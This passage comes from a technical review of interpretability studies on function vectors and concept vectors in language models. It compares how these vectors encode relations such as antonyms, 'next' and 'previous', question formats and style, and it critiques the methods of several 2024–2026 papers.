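| Word beside a star | . big mask . * control . house → control | the prompt |

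In the star versions, the model has to ignore the dots and find the nearest letter or word after the star, or before it in the "previous" versions.

No head scored above 0.16 on these two relations, where the maximum possible score is 0.87. Even in the best head, a pair of prompts with the same relation was more similar than a pair with different relations at most 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. The concept vectors grouped the prompts by the familiar lists they involved or by whether they contained words or letters. Yet Llama 3.1 70B got 98% of the list items and 62% of the star problems right. Opiełka and colleagues infer that the model solves them with other strategies, without a reusable representation of "next".

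The comparison with antonyms is somewhat uneven, because the three verbal relations are very different from one another, whereas "previous" and "next" both describe neighbours in an order. Encoding "neighbour" would not raise a head's score. It is also debatable whether Monday–Tuesday and the star problems involve the same relation, since the first requires a memorised order and the second a position in the prompt. A model might reasonably handle them separately. That objection doesn't apply to the two star versions, which differ only in whether the items are letters or words, yet their vectors still clustered by the type of item.

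Opiełka and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could miss a nonlinear code. Suppose a head represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points around a circle and "next" as a step from one point to the following one. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday would then point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90, and the seven steps would add up to zero. The head would apply one consistent rule, a turn of a seventh of a circle, but its concept score would be close to zero because no single direction stands for "next".

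Opiełka and colleagues reply that verbal and abstract relations gave clearly different results under the same method, and that the model also struggled with abstract tasks. The first point doesn't fully answer the objection, because days and months repeat in a cycle, which makes a circular code an obvious possibility. The objection is weaker for the star problems, which involve no cycle. In their conclusion, the researchers allow that the model may not represent the two relations or may represent them poorly.

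### Letter strings

If a model has no general concept of "next", it should struggle when the order is unfamiliar. Researchers can test this with letter-string analogies, such as "if 'abc' becomes 'abd', then 'ghi' should become 'ghj'". They shuffle the alphabet and show the new order in the prompt, so the rule stays the same but the memorised order no longer helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Lewis and Mitchell, used such problems to compare three GPT models with people. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), the 136 people did significantly better than any of the models, whose performance dropped even with small changes to the alphabet.

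Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B problems of this kind, with one solved example in each prompt. They used only "next" because the model's accuracy on "previous" was almost zero.

| Alphabet | Accuracy | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal order | 35% | 4% |
| 2 permutations | 10% | 4% |
| 5 permutations | 5% | 4% |
| 10 permutations | 0% | 4% |
| 20 permutations | 0% | 4% |
| Symbols | 15% | 10% |

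They then compared the concept vectors from these prompts with those from list items and star problems. Each task formed its own cluster. The vectors did not move gradually away from those for list items as the alphabet became more shuffled, as they should have if the model had used one representation for all ordered lists.

The drop in accuracy fits the idea that the model relies on a memorised order, but the evidence is weak. With only 20 prompts per alphabet, 35% is seven correct answers and 5% is one. The model also failed on most problems with the normal alphabet, where a memorised order would have been enough, so something else must have made the task hard. The most likely cause is that the prompts contained just one example. In the same study, concept vectors clustered by surface features after one example even for verbal relations, so prompts like these were poorly suited to finding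 an invariant "next".

Wessel found that accuracy improved with more examples. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 98% of "next letter" problems and 64% of "previous letter" problems after two examples, and 100% of both types after ten. Wessel tested each rule over 500 prompts and counted a trial as correct only if all three letters were right. These tests used the normal alphabet, so they don't show whether more examples would also help when the order is unfamiliar.

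In Gemma 2 2B, Wessel also compared "next" and "previous" prompts that started from the same letters and looked for heads whose output could switch the model from one rule to the other. The head with the largest effect at this stage, in layer 14, also ranked first for the ABA patterns. So at least one head carries information about which of the two rules applies. The letter problems all had the same layout, so we don't know whether the head's output would look similar for days of the week.

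### Abstract patterns

Other work suggests that heads can represent some abstract rules regardless of the words involved. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) applied RSA to patterns such as ABA and ABB. The outputs of two groups of heads mainly reflected a word's role in the pattern, as a variable does in algebra, while those of a third group mainly reflected the word itself.

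Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used longer patterns in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, which compared attention heads with recordings of human brain activity. Each problem had seven items and a missing eighth. For example, the pattern AAABAAA continues with B, so "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" is followed by "risk". The prompt contained three solved examples of the same pattern with different words.

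The researchers calculated a concept score much as the earlier papers did, putting a 1 in the design matrix for each pair of prompts that shared a pattern. Their 1,200 prompts covered eight patterns, three sets of items (English words, German words and symbols) and two formats (open-ended and multiple choice). They scored the heads of 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, removing the top-scoring heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

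In Llama 3.1 70B, the 150 highest-scoring heads were in layers 22 to 39 of 80. From the outputs of about half of these heads, a simple classifier always identified which of the eight patterns a multiple-choice prompt contained. These outputs evidently encoded the pattern, but a test within one format can't show that the representation is the same in another.

Pinier and colleagues also compared formats directly by computing how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of problems, once in the open-ended format and once in multiple choice. The two sets of similarities had an average correlation of 0.40, so the problems' relationships to one another partly carried over. But the correlation would be just as high if switching formats rotated all the vectors together, so it doesn't show that the vectors themselves stayed the same. The researchers warn that their concept score doesn't prove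 format invariance either.

These results are compatible with the failure on "previous" and "next", because the tasks differ. In all eight patterns, the missing item has already appeared in the sequence, so the model can find the answer by working out which earlier position to copy. To continue "Monday" with "Tuesday", it has to recall an order that the prompt doesn't contain. The pattern problems also varied less in layout. Each was a row of seven items with repeats in fixed places, whatever the words and whether or not options followed, while the prompts for "next" ranged from weekdays to rows of dots with a star. A head could tell the patterns apart by which positions match, but that wouldn't help it recognise "next" in a list of days.

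## Does a function vector survive a change of question format?

In their 2026 experiments, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors changed much less. But function vectors keep working when researchers only reword a question, and two vectors can have the same effect even if they point in different directions.

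### Grouping by format

Todd and colleagues chose their heads using open-ended English prompts, so their function vectors may have left out heads that matter for multiple choice. To avoid this, Opiełka and colleagues averaged each head's causal effect over their three input formats. They corrupted prompts by replacing the inputs in the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", instead of shuffling the answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, they summed the outputs of the five heads with the largest effects and compared the sums for every pair of prompts.

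Function vectors from prompts with the same type of format, open-ended or multiple choice, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, although the prompts covered seven relations. A multiple-choice prompt about antonyms therefore gave almost the same function vector as one about plurals. Concept vectors had a mean similarity of 0.55 in this comparison. They grouped mainly by relation, but Opiełka and colleagues also saw a weaker grouping by format, which suggests that concept vectors keep some information about format.

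The researchers then used RSA to score both kinds of vector for relation, as before, and for question type, counting English and French open-ended prompts as the same type. Across the four models and different numbers of heads, concept vectors scored higher than function vectors for relation and lower for question type.

The higher concept scores are not surprising, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept heads for their high concept scores on these prompts. The function vectors' grouping by format is stronger evidence, because nobody chose their heads for sensitivity to format. A vector's concept score is not directly comparable with its question-type score, because the highest possible score with these prompts is about 0.61 for concept and 0.86 for question type.

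### Ruling out simpler explanations

A multiple-choice prompt asks for a letter, and the function vector might change only for that reason. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues removed the letters from the options and had the model answer with a word. Given "spherical" and the options "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy", the correct answer was "flat". The function vectors from these prompts still formed a separate multiple-choice cluster in Llama 3.1 70B, while the concept vectors did not.

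The letters are therefore not the cause, but the prompts also differed in other ways. The multiple-choice prompts used the labels "Instruction" and "Response" and contained three examples, while the open-ended prompts used "Q" and "A" and contained five. The word-answer version also used "Instruction" and "Response". Todd and colleagues' vectors still worked in 20 templates with other labels, so labels alone probably don't change a vector's effect much. However, that test measured accuracy, and a vector's direction could change more than its effect.

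Alternatively, a function vector might combine heads that work in every format with heads that serve only one. The general heads might then represent "antonym" in the same way everywhere, but the specialised heads would hide that similarity. Opiełka and colleagues listed the ten most important heads for each format. Three heads appeared on all three lists, and six appeared only on the multiple-choice list.

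Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of the three common heads clustered by relation more clearly than those of the six specialised heads. Outputs for different relations were still rather similar, presumably because the prompts shared a layout. But even the common heads' outputs for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. So the same heads matter in every format, but their outputs to the residual stream change with the format.

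### A shared part can be hard to see

Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that a head could carry both the relation and the format in one output. In reply, they rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. If the common heads used one direction for "antonym" in every format, it should show up in the cosine, so they conclude that any abstract representation in these heads cannot be read linearly in the same way across formats.

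This only follows if the relation makes up a large enough part of the vector. Suppose a function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, at right angles to each other, so its squared length is 9 + 1 = 10. Two vectors that share only the format part then have a cosine of 9/10, while two that share only the relation part have a cosine of 1/10.

The table compares this case with one in which each format has its own, unrelated direction for every relation.

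| Pair of vectors | One relation direction for all formats | Separate relation directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same format, different relations | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same relation, different formats | 0.10 | 0 |
| Same relation, different formats, after subtracting each format's average vector | 1 | 0 |

Both columns fit the published results, which are a mean of 0.90 within a format type and near-orthogonality between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. A cosine of 0.10 is more than chance would usually produce in so many dimensions, but it looks much like zero on a colour-coded similarity matrix. The two cases differ completely in the last row. If the heads used one direction for "antonym" in all formats, removing the much larger format part would make that direction obvious.

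*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) includes a subtraction of this kind in its definition of a task vector, which is the average hidden state for one task minus the average over all tasks. In the paper's small models, trained on artificial sequences such as rolls of biased dice, the hidden state after a long context is approximately the sum of a general average, a part for the task and a part for the current token. This doesn't show that relation and format add up in the same way in Llama. But Opiełka and colleagues compared vectors without subtracting an average, so they could have missed a smaller component that stays the same in every format.

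### Rewording the question

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested whether function vectors transfer between different wordings of the same task. It used 12 tasks with eight templates each. For antonyms, the templates included "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". Nadaf made a vector from each template and added it to the model's activations on prompts written in each of the other seven. This gave 56 ordered pairs of templates per task, or 4,032 across all 12 tasks and six models. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

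Nadaf made each vector by averaging the residual stream at the last token over 15 few-shot prompts and subtracting the average for the same 15 queries without examples. In the preprint, Nadaf calls this difference a function vector, but it is computed from whole residual-stream states, not by summing the outputs of selected attention heads.

These are some of the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

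| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plural | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Antonym | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Country to capital | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |

For the three strongest tasks that Nadaf singles out (plurals, antonyms and past tenses), changing the template lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on one and raised it slightly on the other two. Spanish translation had the largest loss, 17.6 points. Most failures came from poor source vectors. One antonym template, "{X} has the opposite meaning of", produced a vector that reached only 10% accuracy even on that same template, while the best antonym template reached 92%. In all six models, a vector's accuracy on its own template correlated strongly with its accuracy on the others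 (0.80 to 0.93).

Nadaf also sorted the templates into four styles: natural sentences, symbolic notation, questions and formal statements. Vectors transferred about as well between styles as within them. The averages on the base Llama model were 43.8% and 42.4%, and no model showed a statistically significant difference. Nadaf concludes that the vectors capture an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style.

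That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because every test prompt states the task. The model doesn't need a vector to convey the idea of an antonym when the prompt already contains the word "antonym" or "opposite". Similarly, the templates for capitals ask for the capital by name, yet the base Llama model got only 8% right without a vector. It got 84% right with five examples, so it evidently knew most of the capitals, and the vector may have changed how it answered more than which task it did. Adding a vector from another task would help to separate these effects. If an antonym vector also improved accuracy on capitals, much of the gain would have nothing to do with the relation.

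### Does the angle predict the effect?

Nadaf found that the cosine between two templates' vectors barely predicts how well one works in place of the other, which suggests that vectors don't lose their effect as they move apart. The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variance in transfer accuracy, depending on the model, and adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points.

Many pairs with a cosine above 0.80 still transferred poorly, with accuracy below 40%. Some of these failures involved tasks for which no vector worked well, but thousands came from source vectors whose tasks had passed a 10% accuracy minimum. Similar directions are therefore not enough for good transfer.

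Opiełka and colleagues' result raises the opposite question, whether similar directions are necessary. Nadaf's data are less informative here because most of the cosines were high, and vectors that resemble each other can't show much about vectors at right angles. The regression also seems to count each pair of templates once for every layer tested, which would explain sample sizes above 10,000 for a model with 672 pairs. Steering works much better at some layers than at others, and that variation could hide a modest effect of the cosine.

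### Different directions, same effect

Two orthogonal vectors can have the same effect if they differ only in parts of the residual stream that the rest of the model does not use. For example, if the residual stream had two numbers and the rest of the model used only the first, the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) would have the same effect because both add 1 to the first number.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for real models. For a small steering strength α, adding v changes the output scores by approximately

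αJv,

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output score changes when each number in the residual stream changes slightly. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv,

and v + n has the same approximate effect as v. In the two-number example, v is (1, 1) and n is (0, −2). The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. When the null space contains any direction other than zero, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect to a first approximation.

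This shows that a function vector can change direction without changing its effect, but not that function vectors from different formats are equivalent. J depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. The approximation also gets worse as α increases, and Opiełka and colleagues got their best steering results with α at 10 or 15.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two models. For each trait they made one vector from the difference in means and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the measured traits in the outputs differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Many directions might therefore have the same effect. However, the test compares the two vectors with each other, and two vectors that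 both had little effect would also get similar scores. The result also might not apply to vectors for a relation, because the traits concern tone and style.

A more informative test is to patch activations from two kinds of prompt into the same new prompt and compare the results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, did this with prompts that contained either instructions or examples. They used attention heads whose outputs, when passed through the model's output layer, correspond to words for the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms or "cities" for capitals. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 73% of these heads were active for both kinds of prompt, on average across tasks. Davidson and colleagues had found only 4 shared heads out of 20 in the same model when they chose heads by causal effect.

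Yang and colleagues patched the heads' average outputs into queries with no examples or instructions. The outputs improved accuracy by similar amounts whether they came from instructions or from examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have the same effect. So a model can carry a task signal that works the same way for both kinds of prompt. Both ask for the same word, though, so this experiment doesn't show whether the signal would be the same in multiple choice.

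The closest evidence on function-vector heads comes from Opiełka and colleagues, who patched the heads' outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended ones. Some of these outputs still raised the probability of the right answer, even though their direction differed between the two formats.

### "Antonym in multiple-choice format"

Differences in what the model has to do explain much of the apparent conflict. "The opposite of clean is" and "What is the antonym of clean?" both require the model to produce "dirty". In multiple choice, it has to compare the options and give the letter "b". A vector that helps carry out the task could reasonably stay much the same when only the wording changes, but change a lot when the procedure changes.

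Differences in the expected answer can't fully explain why function vectors group by format. In the word-answer version of multiple choice, the model had to give the same kind of answer as in an open-ended question, but the vectors still grouped by format. French prompts require different words from English ones, yet Opiełka and colleagues report near-orthogonality for the switch to multiple choice, not for the switch to French. Whether the model has to produce the answer itself or select it from a list seems to matter more.

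They think a function vector encodes something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", while a concept vector encodes "antonym". On this view, the function vector still contains abstract information, because it distinguishes between relations within a format, but it combines that information with the form of the question. They describe function vectors as portable within families of prompts, which would be consistent with the results from Todd and colleagues' 20 templates and Nadaf's rewordings.

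Opiełka and colleagues also draw a conclusion for theories of in-context learning. In a mathematical model by Bu and colleagues (2025), a language model retrieves a single vector aᶠ for each function f, such as "give the antonym". Opiełka and colleagues propose replacing it with

a(f, φ),

where φ is the input format. There would then be one vector for antonyms in open-ended questions and another for antonyms in multiple choice. They suggest that training would lead to several format-specific solutions instead of a single one for the whole task.

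The notation fits the results, but it leaves open how the two arguments combine. One possibility is

a(f, φ) = c(f) + g(φ),

where c(f) is a relation part that stays the same in every format and g(φ) is a format part that stays the same for every relation. That is the first column of the earlier table, in which a common "antonym" direction lies beneath a much larger format component. In the second column, the relation part also changes with φ, and no single direction for "antonym" remains to be found. Subtracting each format's average from the existing vectors would be a cheap way to find out which description is closer.

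## What does a function vector contain?

A function vector for GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers, and researchers can't tell from the numbers alone that it came from, for example, antonym prompts. To find out what it encodes, they have to compare it with other vectors, translate it into words or study how it affects the model's behavior. These approaches have produced rather different answers.

### Traces of every attribute

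Opiełka and colleagues (2025) examined the 100 attention heads that make up the function vector of Llama 3.1 70B. They gave each head five RSA scores, one for each attribute of the prompts: relation, question type, response type, source of the answer and language.

All five attributes were detectable in the heads. Question type was the strongest, while the relation was present but not decisive. The researchers conclude that these heads are especially sensitive to whether the model has to extract an answer from the prompt or produce one itself. The highest possible scores for relation and question type are similar on these data, between 0.8 and 0.9, so the scale of the scores doesn't explain the difference between the two.

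The choice of prompts doesn't seem to explain it either. When Opiełka and colleagues repeated the causal search for the antonym task, adding French and multiple-choice prompts to the English ones, 89 of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

However, the data can't fully separate the attributes. In the nine datasets for antonyms, categories and translation, every multiple-choice prompt contains the answer and asks for a letter, and no open-ended prompt does either. Three of the five attributes therefore have identical design matrices on these prompts, and a head sensitive to only one of them would get the same score for all three. Finding a trace of an attribute in a head also doesn't show that later layers use that trace.

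Among all the heads in the model, not just those in the function vector, the highest-scoring ones for question type and for the source of the answer were in early layers. The best heads for language and response type were in late layers, and those for relation were in between. This order would make sense if the model first identifies the kind of question and only later determines the form of the answer.

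### Translating a vector into words

RSA can only test for attributes that a researcher thought of in advance. The logit lens avoids this limit by ranking all the tokens in the vocabulary. It treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one and multiplies it by the model's output matrix to get a score for each token.

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson decoded their task vectors in this way, and Todd and colleagues did the same with function vectors. These are some of the highest-ranked tokens:

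| Vector | Task | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task vector, LLaMA 13B | Previous letter | unknown, alphabet, preceding |
| Task vector, LLaMA 13B | French to English | latin, English, equivalent |
| Task vector, LLaMA 13B | Country to capital | Paris, capital, cities |
| Function vector, GPT-J | Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris |
| Function vector, GPT-J | Past tense | received, changed, killed |
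| Function vector, GPT-J | Plural | cards, stocks, helmets |
| Function vector, GPT-J | Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong |
| Function vector, GPT-J | English to French | masc, embr |

Several task vectors decode to words that describe the task, such as "preceding" and "English". Hendel, Geva and Globerson point out that these words never appeared in the prompts, so the model can't have copied them. But the decoded words also include a lot of noise, such as "Mason" and "Santi" in the top ten for French-to-English translation, and it is easy to pick out the relevant ones once you know the task.

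The function vectors more often decode to possible answers. The plural vector gives plural nouns, and the capitals vector gives capital cities. The antonym vector is an exception, since almost any word can be the antonym of some other word. Its tokens suggest the idea of reversal. The French vector gives mostly nonsense, even though it makes GPT-J translate 44.7% of test words correctly.

### Rebuilding a vector from its words

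If the capitals vector worked only by promoting the names of capitals, any other vector that promoted the same names should work about as well. To test this, Todd and colleagues decoded each function vector into a probability for every token, kept the top 100 tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. They then optimised a new vector to decode to those probabilities and added it to zero-shot prompts in place of the original. They also built a version that matched the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens.

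| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The rebuilt vectors matched the target probabilities almost perfectly, but those based on 100 tokens were nearly useless on four of the six tasks. The antonym vector evidently depends on more than its top 100 tokens, which include "lesser" and "counterpart". The top tokens help most on the capitals task, perhaps because there are few capitals and the model only has to choose among them.

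The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J's output matrix turns 4,096 numbers into about 50,000 scores, so two vectors that point in different directions should hardly ever give exactly the same probabilities. An exact match would recover almost the whole direction of the original. But the optimisation compares probabilities, and most tokens have tiny ones, so it can leave sizeable errors in the vector even when the probabilities match closely. The drop from 83.2% to 29.0% on capitals shows that these errors matter, but not that part of the vector is impossible to express as token scores. Todd and colleagues claim only that the top tokens leave out something the vector's effect depends on.

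### Adding and subtracting tasks

Todd and colleagues also asked whether function vectors have parts that can be recombined. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first country, name its capital, or copy the last country. The researchers made a function vector for each of these tasks and combined them to get a fourth, which should name the capital of the last country:

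v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy)

This works if each vector is the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation. The two "first" parts then cancel, and so do the two "copy" parts, leaving "last" and "capital". This is the same kind of structure considered for relation and format in the previous section.

These are the results for GPT-J on all eight combined tasks, each applied to the last item in a list:

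| Operation on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Function vector made for this task | Vector made by addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
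| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |

The combined vector did better than the directly extracted one on every task except French, although the difference for plurals was negligible. On three tasks it also beat a prompt with ten examples. This is surprising for capitals, where the examples gave only 32%. GPT-J may often fail to infer from the examples that the task is about the last country, while the combined vector supplies the position and the operation from two easier tasks.

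Addition therefore works well for some operations and hardly at all for others. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms, which a vector can trigger together. The antonym and French results show that this separation isn't general. A combined vector might also score low because one of its three source vectors is poor.

### Steering towards an answer nobody can read

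In a preprint on how well vectors transfer between wordings, Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the model's own activations. For each of 72 task-model pairs, Nadaf ran prompts with no examples and no added vector, decoded the residual stream at each layer and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-ranked tokens. The answer counted as decodable if it was in the top ten for more than 10% of queries at the best layer, and the task counted as steerable if adding its vectors gave an average accuracy above 10%.

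| | Steerable | Not steerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected cases where the answer could be decoded but steering failed. There were only three, all in Mistral models, compared with ten where steering worked but the answer could not be decoded. For example, in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering with vectors for capital cities gave 66.5% accuracy on average, but without the vector the right capital was in the top ten for at most 5.6% of queries at any layer.

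Decoding the vectors themselves was no more informative. Even vectors with more than 90% accuracy decoded mostly to fragments such as "aber" and "oman", and on average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers for the task in any model. Todd and colleagues' vectors for plurals and past tenses, by contrast, decoded to suitable words. Nadaf used different models and made the vectors from whole residual-stream states, and either difference might explain why the results differ.

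Nadaf concludes that a function vector contains an instruction to compute something, not an answer. The same capitals vector is used for every country, so it can't contain the answer to any one query. It could promote all capitals and leave the model to select the right one, but then capitals should appear when Nadaf decodes the vector. The layer results also fit the earlier evidence that later layers have to process the vector. For capitals in the base Llama model, adding the vector worked best around the sixth of 32 layers, while the logit lens usually found the answer only after layer 20, if it found it at all.

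The ten cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because the steering test had a looser standard than the logit lens test. Steering counted as a success if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, up to five for capitals. The logit lens test counted only the answer's first token as the next token. A model that continued with "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but could fail the logit lens test.

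Another of Nadaf's results suggests that this matters. With the capitals vector added to the base Llama model, the right answer was in the logit lens's top ten for at most 7.8% of queries at any layer. At the last layer, the logit lens should closely match the model's own next-token prediction, so if the steered model was about to write the capital, the capital should have ranked near the top there. More likely, the model often wrote something else first, or Nadaf's test looked for the wrong version of the token, since many tokenisers use different tokens for a word with and without a space before it.

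The same problem might explain a difference between model families. When Nadaf added a vector for naming an object's colour to the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the share of right answers that ranked in the top ten rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama and Gemma, the vectors hardly changed this share for the tasks that were steerable but not decodable. Nadaf suggests that vectors write the answer into the residual stream in Mistral and redirect attention or MLPs in the other models. Differences between the tokenisers could produce a similar pattern, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

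Nadaf then tried a more powerful decoder, a probe built from a two-layer neural network. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from activations. A large enough probe can memorise its training data, so Nadaf tested this one on words it had not seen in training and required it to beat an identical probe trained on shuffled answers by at least five percentage points.

It recovered five of the ten answers. When the task was to give the first letter of a word, its top ten for the instruction-tuned Gemma model included the right letter 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the logit lens. In these cases the activations contained the information in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode.

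Only two of the other five cases, first letters in the base Llama model and synonyms in Mistral, are evidence that the answer is missing, and a larger probe might still find it. The remaining three involve the colours of objects. There are so few common colours that a probe can put the right one in its top ten without using the activations, and the control probes scored 88% or more. No real probe could have beaten them by much, so the test couldn't have found the answer even if it was there.

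Calling the content an instruction is still reasonable, mainly because one vector works for many queries rather than because decoders fail. Nobody has yet identified the operation that the vector starts. In Nadaf's experiment, that operation might be quite simple, since the prompts already name the task.

### Exact tasks and changes of style

If a function vector is an instruction, it may not be able to hold every kind of instruction. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which are made without looking for particular attention heads. To make an in-context vector, researchers take pairs of texts, one without a desired property and one with it, and find the main direction in which the model's activations differ. They add this vector at every layer and every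 token, whereas Brumley and colleagues added function vectors at one layer, about a third of the way through the model.

A comparison of function vectors and in-context vectors used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Function vectors did better on the four tasks with exact answers: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising a word. In-context vectors did better on two tasks that change the style of a text, rewriting toxic sentences and turning negative reviews into positive ones.

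| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalise a word (correct) | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Rewrite a toxic sentence (judged safe) | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Make a negative review positive (judged positive) | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

On the style tasks, function vectors did worse than no vector at all, though the result for toxic sentences varied greatly between runs. In-context vectors scored high, but their outputs were much more repetitive, and Brumley and colleagues left the most repetitive ones out of the scores. When they laid out the example texts differently, the model wrote more fluently and the steering was somewhat weaker. On capitalisation, another layout change made the score differ between 66.5% and 25.9%, and the lower score is no better than with no vector.

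The comparison also favoured in-context vectors in one respect, because the researchers tuned the strength of these vectors and the number of examples for each task. They left the strength of function vectors fixed because varying it produced incoherent text. Adding the function vector in the middle of the model, instead of a third of the way through, improved its results on style by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved them by up to 21%. So function vectors contain some information about style, but the usual procedure doesn't make good use of it.

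Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors worked best on tasks where the top 20 heads had large causal effects, such as capital cities, and that these effects were small for toxic sentences. They infer that a few heads can carry an exact mapping from inputs to outputs, while a style depends on more of the model. The way researchers choose the heads may also contribute to the difference. The causal effect is measured on a single correct token, but a rewritten review could begin with almost any word, so the measure may miss heads that matter for tone.

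### Relations as people judge them

Function vectors also seem to contain some of the structure that people see in relations. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, improved ordinary function vectors by training them. They added a vector to the model, measured how far the model's prediction was from the right word, and adjusted the numbers in the vector to reduce the error, while keeping the model's weights fixed. For some relations, ten word pairs were enough to train the vector.

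On Todd and colleagues' six main tasks, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy was 5.1% without a vector, 42.3% with the original function vectors and 75.2% with the fine-tuned ones. Vectors trained from a random starting point usually did less well, which suggests the original vectors already contained something useful.

Kang and colleagues then compared GPT-J with people's judgments of how similar the relations in different word pairs are. For example, people consider black–white more like happy–sad than like happy–joyful. The researchers gave the model each word pair, added a vector at layer 12 and recorded the outputs of layer 13's attention heads. They then correlated the differences between these outputs with the differences people had reported in two earlier experiments.

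| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No vector | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Original function vector | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned function vector | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The method itself may cause some of the rise from the first row. The set-up implies that each word pair received the vector for its own relation. If so, any two antonym pairs received the same vector, which would make their activations more alike whatever the vector contained. The comparison between the original and fine-tuned vectors doesn't have this problem. Fine-tuning clearly helped in the second experiment but not in the first. Even in the second experiment, a trained vector shows what the model can respond to, which may be more than it originally stored in its activations.

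Like Todd and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found that vectors can be combined. To solve analogies such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?", they added together vectors for 118 relations, weighting each according to how well it led the model from "blindness" to "sight". On 40 analogies between distant subjects, Llama 3.1 8B had the right word among its top five answers 74% of the time with this method, up from 57.5% without it. The method made little difference on easier analogies, which the model could probably solve by association.

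### When the vector does a different task

Most of these studies assume that a vector encodes a task if it was made from examples of that task and improves accuracy on it. A 2026 forum post describes an experiment in which this assumption failed. The post has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and one family of tasks.

Each task was to shift a month forward by a fixed number. With a shift of three, March becomes June and November becomes February. The experimenters used Todd and colleagues' method to make a function vector for each shift from 0 to 11. They did this once with examples from all twelve months and once with examples from only some of them. The prompts always had the same number of examples, so months repeated more often when there were fewer to choose from.

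All the vectors passed the usual checks. The model could do the tasks from the examples, two vectors made from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, and adding the vectors to zero-shot prompts improved accuracy, from 8% to 26% for the worst set.

The experimenters then looked at which months the model was producing. Many of the vectors made it name a month next to the one in the query, whatever the shift was supposed to be. For February and a shift of five, the answer would be January or March instead of July. The margin in this table is the share of right answers minus the share of neighbouring months, averaged over the nine shifts for which a neighbour is always wrong:

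| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, hardest shift | Margin with vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
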